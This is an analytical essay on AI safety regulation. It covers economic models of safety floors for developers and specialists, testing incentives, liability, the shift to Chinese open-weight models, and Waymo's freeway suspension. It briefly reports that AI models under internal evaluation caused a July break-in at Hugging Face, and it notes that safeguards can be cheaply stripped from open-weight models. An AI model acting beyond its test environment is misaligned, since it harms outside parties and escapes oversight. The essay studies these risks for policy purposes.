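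A floor of 0.6 on D raises safety to 0.6. D would lose money if it did all the work, so G contributes about 0.05, just enough to keep D from giving up. Higher floors, up to 2, raise safety further. Above 2, at least one company would lose money, so the product disappears.

The law can also set a floor for G:

| Floor | G contributes | D contributes | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
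| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 on D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 on D | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.3 on G | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.25 on G, 0.45 on D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 on G, 1 on D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Adding a floor of 0.25 for G removes the problem, whatever D's floor is, because G can no longer do less than it would have done without the law. A much lower floor for G is not enough, since G would still cut its work if its floor were 0.1 and D's were 0.45.

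### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any positive values of r, c0 and c1, some floor on D below the unregulated level will backfire, as long as neither company takes all the revenue. They expect the same proof to work if costs rise faster than the square of the work. The theorem establishes only that harmful floors exist, and their range may be narrow. When D can afford to do all the work, the range is half as wide as G's unregulated contribution. If G received 20% of the revenue instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

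A floor can also become weak over time. Suppose safety work becomes a quarter cheaper for both companies, so that they would reach a safety level of 0.67 without regulation. The floor of 0.6, which used to raise safety, now lowers it, because G can leave all the work to D and the product stops at 0.6. Regulators might not notice, since the product would still meet the standard.

A single safety floor for several industries may be strict in one and weak in another. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, applying the same floor to three specialists reduces safety for two of them and in total.

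Regulating one industry can lower safety in another. Suppose G sells to two identical specialists and its safety work benefits both. Without regulation, G contributes 0.5 and both products reach 0.75. If the law sets a floor of 0.7 for only one specialist, G cuts its contribution to 0.25. The regulated product then falls to 0.7 and the unregulated one to 0.5. A floor of 0.9 would have the same effect on the unregulated product, though it would make the regulated one safer. The effect is smaller if G has many customers. If one of ten identical specialists were regulated, G would cut its safety work by at most a tenth.

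The paper also analyses a version of the model in which both companies choose how much to invest in performance as well as safety, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. In a revision from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on D still backfires, provided safety and performance don't interfere so much that a company would rather invest in only one of them. The printed theorem sets this floor just below G's own unregulated level. That is probably a misprint for the final level, since a floor just under 0.25 changes nothing in the example above.

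In the revision, Laufer and colleagues also examined whether the companies could avoid the problem by negotiating their shares after learning of the rule. They simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and compared three ways of choosing the shares: maximising the companies' total profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller of their two profits. Some floors backfired under each method.

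But negotiation can make the damage much smaller. One example in the first version of the paper has a floor of 0.49 and shares that maximise total profit. G's share rises to about 88%, and G contributes 0.245, almost as much as without the law. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. D is left with no profit, so it might well refuse the deal.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. The technology site Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). That headline is too broad, because in the model the weakest floors have no effect and a floor on the developer alone never lowers safety.

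It also leaves out politics. A weak law might make a stricter one easier to pass, or it might let legislators say they have already dealt with the issue. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers both possibilities and finds the evidence unclear.

### Rules that both companies would want

The result is more hopeful in the last row of the table, where floors of 0.5 for G and 1 for D double safety and raise both companies' earnings from 0.1875 to 0.25.

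They can't reach that outcome just by agreeing to do more. If G contributed 0.5 without a law, D would add only 0.25. D's profit would rise to 0.3125 and G's would fall to 0.125, so G wouldn't take the risk. The law solves this by making D contribute what it would have agreed to.

Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies can benefit from floors slightly above what each would do anyway. In the version with two attributes, this holds if safety and performance neither hinder nor help each other too much. If work on one already makes the other much cheaper, the companies may gain nothing from higher floors, though the floors could still be worth having for the public's sake, because neither company's profit includes harm to outsiders.

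Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. But companies can also have more self-interested motives. Whirlpool, for example, lobbied for strict energy standards after investing in efficient refrigerators.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and that developers shouldn't have to manage risks alone. The model supports putting duties on both developers and the industries, but it also shows why rules for the industries alone could achieve less than expected.

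### Can one company do the other's safety work?

The model treats safety as a single quantity, so a unit from D is as good as a unit from G. In practice, a bank can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't protect the underlying AI model from theft.

A weak floor can backfire only if D can make up for the safety work that G cuts. Suppose D in the example could add at most 0.25, however much it spent. If G cut its work, either the product would miss the floor or G would lose more revenue than it saved. G would therefore keep contributing 0.25, and no weak floor would backfire. This means the danger is greatest for kinds of safety that either company can provide, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

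The model also assumes that D never makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model to improve its performance can weaken its safeguards, especially if its weights are open. In that case, a floor on D would help stop D from undoing G's safety work, a benefit the economic model omits.

### What if enforcement is weak?

Laufer and colleagues assume that nobody breaks the rules, but a requirement can still backfire when enforcement is weak. Suppose D expects a fine of only 0.01 for missing the 0.45 floor, after allowing for the chance of not being caught. If G did nothing, D would rather pay the fine than comply. So G contributes 0.1, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for D. The product ends up at 0.45, the same as under strict enforcement, but G contributes more of that safety.

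Poor tests could make the outcome worse, because if D can pass a test without making the product much safer, true safety may end up below the floor. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies regulators who must judge compliance from a limited number of test results. It concludes that companies can randomise to exploit some appealing requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users. It suggests replacing these with measures that are harder to exploit, or setting a more conservative rule.

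### Does safety sell?

In the model, customers pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, the companies would do little or no safety work without a law, so a weak floor would have nothing to reduce. If customers paid half as much extra, the range of harmful floors would be half as wide.

Customers don't always reward safety. According to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign that failed to give it an edge over its competitors. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated AI developers and users who learn about unsafe products from the media. Safe development spread only if the coverage was reliable enough and neither access to it nor safety cost too much.

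A weak requirement is therefore more likely to backfire when it covers harms that customers notice, such as bad advice from a chatbot. A hospital might pay more for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same AI model to plan an attack. If companies do almost nothing to prevent such attacks, even a modest legal minimum will probably help.

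### A model in which weak floors do no harm

Much depends on when the companies agree on payment. In the original example, they fix their shares before G does any work, so G gets the same revenue from a product at 0.45 whether G did half the safety work or none.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the developer instead invests in safety first and then negotiates an access fee with each of several competing firms. Each firm can do further safety training of its own. A safer model saves the firms money on training and accidents, so they will pay more for it, and a developer that cuts its safety work has to accept a lower fee.

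Tsoy finds that a safety floor does not backfire. A floor below the level the firms already reach changes nothing, while a higher floor raises safety and never makes the developer invest less than it would with no floor. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer's result to Laufer's model, which has simpler costs and does not directly represent competition or bargaining.

The timing of payment probably explains much of this. Under the 0.45 floor in the example, G could contribute 0.2 at a cost of 0.04 and save D 0.14. Both would gain if D paid G, say, 0.09 to do so, but a fixed revenue share rules out that deal. If the companies can negotiate after G has shown what it has done, G has much less to gain from skimping on safety.

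In Tsoy's model, the developer may still invest too little in safety because the firms keep part of the benefit. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. A subsidy could correct the developer's underinvestment, but the government would have to fund it.

The two models share many policy implications. In both, a floor on the developer doesn't lower the safety of the final product, and a strict floor on the specialist raises it, unless the rules are so strict that companies give up. The models differ on the effect of floors slightly below what the market would deliver.

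Tsoy's bargaining looks more realistic where a large customer can inspect a model before agreeing on a price. A small business that signs a standard contract may be unable to negotiate or to tell how much safety work the developer has done. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and covers small, frequent errors, not catastrophes. Like Laufer's, the main analysis has only one developer. If customers could easily switch to a rival's model, a developer that stopped its safety work might lose them, which would discourage free-riding even under a fixed revenue share.

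### Other models of AI rules

The model of backfiring grew out of *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which the same researchers studied how a developer and one or more specialists divide revenue and effort without regulation. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to laws that exempt open-source models from some duties. In that paper, a regulator chooses how open an AI model must be to qualify for the exemption and how large the penalties are. The best choice depends partly on how well the general model performs initially.

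A minimum safety standard alone gives companies no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose that companies submit their models to a regulator, which rejects any below the minimum and rewards those that exceed it by more than their peers. In experiments, their mechanism raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. A reward based on the finished product would not by itself stop a developer from leaving the safety work to a specialist, so the regulator would also have to consider who receives the reward.

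Liability is another way to reach both companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that bears none of the loss will tend to do too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that use AI and have to check its work. Checking produces tools and knowledge that help everyone, but each company pays for its own. The less of the harm a company has to pay for, the less it checks, and if it pays for none, it stops checking.

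### Do developers behave this way?

There is no good evidence yet that weak safety requirements make AI less safe. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) asserts that companies generally respond to regulation by pushing risk onto users and intermediaries, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Low spending on safety wouldn't prove that a weak law backfired either, because developers have reasons to spend too little even without one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists fierce competition, high upfront costs and research that benefits rivals as well as the company that pays for it. To show that a rule backfired, researchers would need to find that a developer did less safety work after its customers became subject to the rule, and that the customers didn't fully make up the difference.

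Researchers could use the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to test the theory. They could measure how safe general-purpose models are in uses such as recruitment, before and after specialists adapt them, and repeat the measurements once the duties begin in December 2027. If the general models became less safe and the adapted products only just met the standard, that would fit the theory. However, the EU also has rules for developers of general-purpose models, so finding no decline would be weak evidence about a law that left those developers out.

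## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Legislators are unlikely to repeat New Jersey's mistake with AI, because few AI rules restrict what companies may sell once a rival launches a product. But AI rules have other weaknesses. Developers often run the tests that determine whether their legal duties apply, so they may benefit from testing less thoroughly for dangers. Their customers can also switch to models that the rules don't cover.

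Few writers have compared AI rules with older safety laws. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Washington University Law Review, 2026) compares California's vetoed SB 1047 with the safety laws of the Industrial Revolution, and several writers have drawn on the history of seat belts. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with smart-gun or emissions mandates. The comparisons below are therefore original and rest more on analogy than on evidence about AI.

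### No shop to picket

New Jersey's law gave opponents a reason to block the first smart gun sale, and they could easily do so by intimidating dealers. A capability trigger restricts only the developer whose model turns out to be dangerous, so other companies' customers lose nothing and have no reason to protest. The leading AI developers also sell directly over the internet, so opponents can't block sales by putting pressure on dealers.

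A legislature could still recreate the problem, for example by requiring all other developers to adopt a safeguard within a year after any one developer shows that it works. A developer with an effective but expensive safeguard would then have a reason to keep it in the laboratory, like the incumbent in the launch calculation.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. That makes them easier to supervise, but it also makes it easier for them to settle on a common pace, as the American carmakers did with exhaust controls. California got around the carmakers by approving devices from outside companies. This would be harder with AI. A parts maker could build an exhaust device without Ford's help because the device bolted onto the car, but refusal training changes a model's parameters, so only someone with access to them can do it. Outsiders could more easily supply filters and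 misuse monitoring, which work on a model's inputs and outputs. A public body that certified those would be the nearest equivalent to California's board.

### What counts as a safer model?

Shops can sell saws with and without a safety brake at different prices, but companies seldom offer the same hosted AI model with and without safeguards. Researchers therefore usually can't observe how much buyers would pay for the safeguards or compare the harm done by the two versions.

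Regulators also lack a good way to measure AI safety. Congress could tell carmakers to cut exhaust gases by 90%, and the test for child-resistant lighters counts how many young children fail to work one. These measures predict real results fairly well because neither the gases nor the children adapt to the test. People who want to misuse an AI model share what worked and try again, so last month's test score may overstate today's protection. The worst harms are also too rare to show how well safeguards work. A year without an AI-assisted chemical attack could mean that the safeguards were excellent or that nobody competent tried.

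Arbel argues that AI does not yet have a safety device good enough to require, as cars did with the three-point seat belt. He would start with incentives, which might improve safety practices and the tests used to compare them. Regulators could then write better mandates, and courts could use the best practices as a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. The catalytic converter is a partial counterexample, since Congress set its emissions deadline before anyone had a converter ready for production. But Congress could specify exactly how clean a car had to be. For many AI harms, nobody can yet specify such a target, which is a better argument against a technology-forcing deadline than the lack of a finished device.

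In the meantime, regulators can set simpler requirements, such as that a developer secure its model against theft or that an image generator refuse a standard set of requests. Regulators can check whether developers meet these requirements without estimating how many attacks they prevent.

### Who looks for the danger?

Under a capability trigger, finding a danger costs the developer money. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it is there, a thorough test would find it 90% of the time, and a quick test 40%. If the developer finds the capability, it must delay release to build safeguards, at a cost of $200 million. If the developer misses it and releases the model, it can expect to lose $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers.

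| Test | Average cost of delay | Average cost of a missed danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $54 million | $1.5 million | $55.5 million |
| Quick | $24 million | $9 million | $33 million |

The developer does better with the quick test, even if both tests cost the same to run. It would prefer the thorough one only if releasing a dangerous model cost it more than the delay. Strict liability for the harm could make that true, as could having the safeguards ready in advance. If the delay cost only $20 million, the developer would face average costs of $6.9 million with the thorough test and $11.4 million with the quick one. A regulator who wants honest tests should therefore care about both the tests and how well developers prepare for bad results.

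Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers act on this incentive, because a half-hearted test looks the same to them as an honest one that finds nothing. It is encouraging that OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities in August, when an upcoming launch made the warning inconvenient. Its disclosure of the July break-in at Hugging Face is also encouraging. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. But this disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself.

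The July incident also shows a gap in any rule that begins at release, because OpenAI was still evaluating its models internally when they did the damage. A smart gun or saw under test can hurt only the people in the workshop, but an AI model under test can reach strangers' computers. Tests for dangerous capabilities therefore need their own safety rules, and more testing is not automatically safer.

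Amodei wants federal law to require independent testing, and Europe's code of practice already calls for outside evaluators. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. A firm that relies on developers for its next contract shares some of the developers' reasons for not looking hard for problems.

One alternative is to copy the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* (2023) proposes as a model for overseeing new technologies. The IIHS, a nonprofit founded in the late 1950s, helped shift attention from avoiding crashes to surviving them, which put more responsibility on carmakers and less on drivers. Motor insurers fund it, and they save money when cars become safer. An AI equivalent would need funders who lose money when models cause harm. Insurers could fill that role for common business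 losses, but less easily for a catastrophe that no insurer could afford to cover.

### Customers who go elsewhere

American companies can already use capable AI models made where American safety law doesn't apply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why companies use Chinese open-weight models. They sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

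*Joint Investigation Report* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, announced the findings under the subtitle "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The two Republican chairmen who wrote the report want the United States to build competing open models and rely less on China's, so they had a reason to stress the dangers. But they also concluded that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. That conclusion is probably sound, because it is unflattering to American developers.

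The investigation shows that switching away from American models is practical, so a rule that made them much more expensive or less useful could push more customers to switch. It doesn't show that safety rules drove customers away. American developers had few legal safety duties, and the companies that switched seem to have done so for ordinary commercial reasons.

A rule requiring safeguards can reduce harm even if some customers switch to models without them. Suppose 1,000 customers each cause 4 units of harm a year with an ordinary model, 1 unit with a safeguarded model and 6 with a foreign model that has no safeguards. Without a rule, total harm is 4,000 units a year. If the rule leads 200 customers to switch to the foreign model and the rest use the safeguarded one, harm falls to 2,000 units, with 1,200 from those who switch and 800 from those who stay. More than 600 customers would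 have to switch for the rule to increase total harm.

That calculation assumes all customers are alike. If ten of them cause nearly all the harm, and those ten leave because the safeguarded model refuses their requests, the rule achieves little even though 99% of customers stay. A refusal rule is therefore better at preventing accidents and casual misuse than at stopping determined attackers, unless the safeguarded model can do something the alternatives can't.

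Such a lead may not last long. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an unnamed American developer's finding that by September 2026 the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have an interest in stressing a rival's dangers, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. If five months is typical, holding back the leading models would give defenders only a little time to repair their systems.

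A government can make switching harder by putting the duty on buyers, as the American needle law did with hospitals. For example, a bank might have to use AI models with certain safeguards, whoever made them. Smalley reports that the chairmen instead recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That may make sense for national security, but it would be a poor safety rule because it would exclude a Chinese model with good safeguards and allow an American one without them.

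### Old models that stay in use

Open-weight models also bring back the problem of old products, because a developer can stop offering a model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American phone carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. An AI model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. Replacing it can take months.

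Removing a model's safeguards is cheap too. The committee estimates that the computing needed to remove them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars. Some people also disabled child-resistant lighters, but they had to disable each one separately, whereas one person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and share the result with everyone.

Models do go out of date, and most businesses will eventually want a better one. Switching to newer models helps reduce accidental harm in ordinary use, but it helps less against attackers, who need only a model that is good enough for their attack.

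Hosted products are much easier to fix. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled more than 4,400 cars because some had driven into closed freeway lanes (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The cars stayed in service and no owner had to take one to a mechanic, because the remedy was a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), an option California's drivers did not have in 1965.

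A quick update doesn't always work. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes, and Wilkins reports that three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates a three-car incident to 5 November, the day before the update. If both accounts describe the same incident, one has the date wrong, and it is unclear whether the update failed or came a day after the incident.

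### When the AI is the safer variant

Waymo's cars are a different case because the AI may be the safer variant and the human driver the ordinary product. A rule that keeps these cars off the road could increase injuries, even if videos make the cars look dangerous.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

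Outside researchers found much the same. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

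IIHS could do this only because Waymo voluntarily shares its mileage. Other robotaxi companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even with Waymo's figures, the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. An outside tester of AI models would also depend on the developer for data, so a right to that data would matter as much as the tester's independence.

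On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department said the cars had kept entering work zones despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything, then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

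Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), had warned in July against judging these cars too harshly. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive also quotes him saying that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video". That is good advice in general, but it doesn't settle the November case, because the recall notice lists a pattern of at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

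The 82% figure doesn't settle it either, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Its cars could be far safer than human drivers in a city and still be dangerous to a road crew on a freeway. According to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), the industry had expected the opposite, since freeways have no jaywalkers or left turns across traffic. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so past miles may be a poor guide to the current cars. He thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

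Some passengers will now make the same freeway trips with human drivers, and if Waymo is nearly as safe on freeways as it is on city streets, some of them will be hurt as a result. But the people at risk in a work zone are road workers, who never chose to ride in a Waymo. A fault in shared software can also send car after car into the same closure.

California's order suspending Waymo's freeway service was reasonable mainly because it was narrow. Waymo could keep serving city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that freeway service can resume once Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Given the evidence from city streets, a ban on all its cars would have been much harder to justify.

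Partly automated cars raise the older worry about careless users. IIHS notes that people supervising these cars tend to lose attention, and that many trust the automation too much. Someone who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may likewise stop checking its answers. The passenger in a driverless car has nothing to supervise, so full automation might avoid the behavioural offset that partial automation creates.

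### Safeguards first, or release first?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio sided with putting safeguards first when they supported SB 1047. The main argument for their position is that a dangerous model would often harm people who neither bought nor sold it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The banks' customers could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer AI model. A court might later make a developer pay for such damage, but only if the victims can bring the developer to court and it has enough money.

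The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, fears that rules like this would hold back useful systems. Its *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* looks back to 2017, when Congress considered but failed to pass a national framework for driverless cars. It argues that introducing the cars sooner and in more places would have saved many lives, and that keeping things as they are can be just as risky as moving ahead. RealClearMarkets' *AI Doomsayers Shouldn't Fear Human Progress* (2023), an opinion piece, adds that safety improves through trial and error, and that companies that spend their time satisfying regulators will take longer to invent AI's equivalent of the seat belt.

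Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

California's experience weakens the claim that such rules freeze a technology. Companies there need one permit to test driverless cars and another to put them into service, yet Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles in the state. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that the number of companies with a permit to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. The permit rules may have discouraged some, though others may have run out of money or fallen too far behind. R Street's estimate of lost lives also depends on how safe the cars of 2018 would have been. Waymo built its good safety record later, after years of gradual expansion.

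The disagreement is partly about which kind of harm matters most. Suppose a new medical model would prevent 200 deaths a year, but someone could also misuse it to kill 100,000 people. Adding safeguards would delay the model by six months, which would lead to 100 deaths. The delay is worthwhile if the safeguards lower the chance of the misuse by more than 0.1 percentage points. No test can measure so small a change, so both sides can look at the same evidence and keep their views. RAND's conclusion is more convincing for traffic accidents, which happen often enough to count and give companies a chance to learn from them.

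Developers of hosted models have a middle option. They can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and then expand or withdraw access, much as Waymo moves from closed courses to phased tests on public roads. Developers of open-weight models can't do this because they can't recall the weights once they are public. The case for acting before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but it is also most doubtful that their safeguards will last. If someone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars, a rule that allows dangerous open-weight models only with lasting safeguards is effectively a ban for now.
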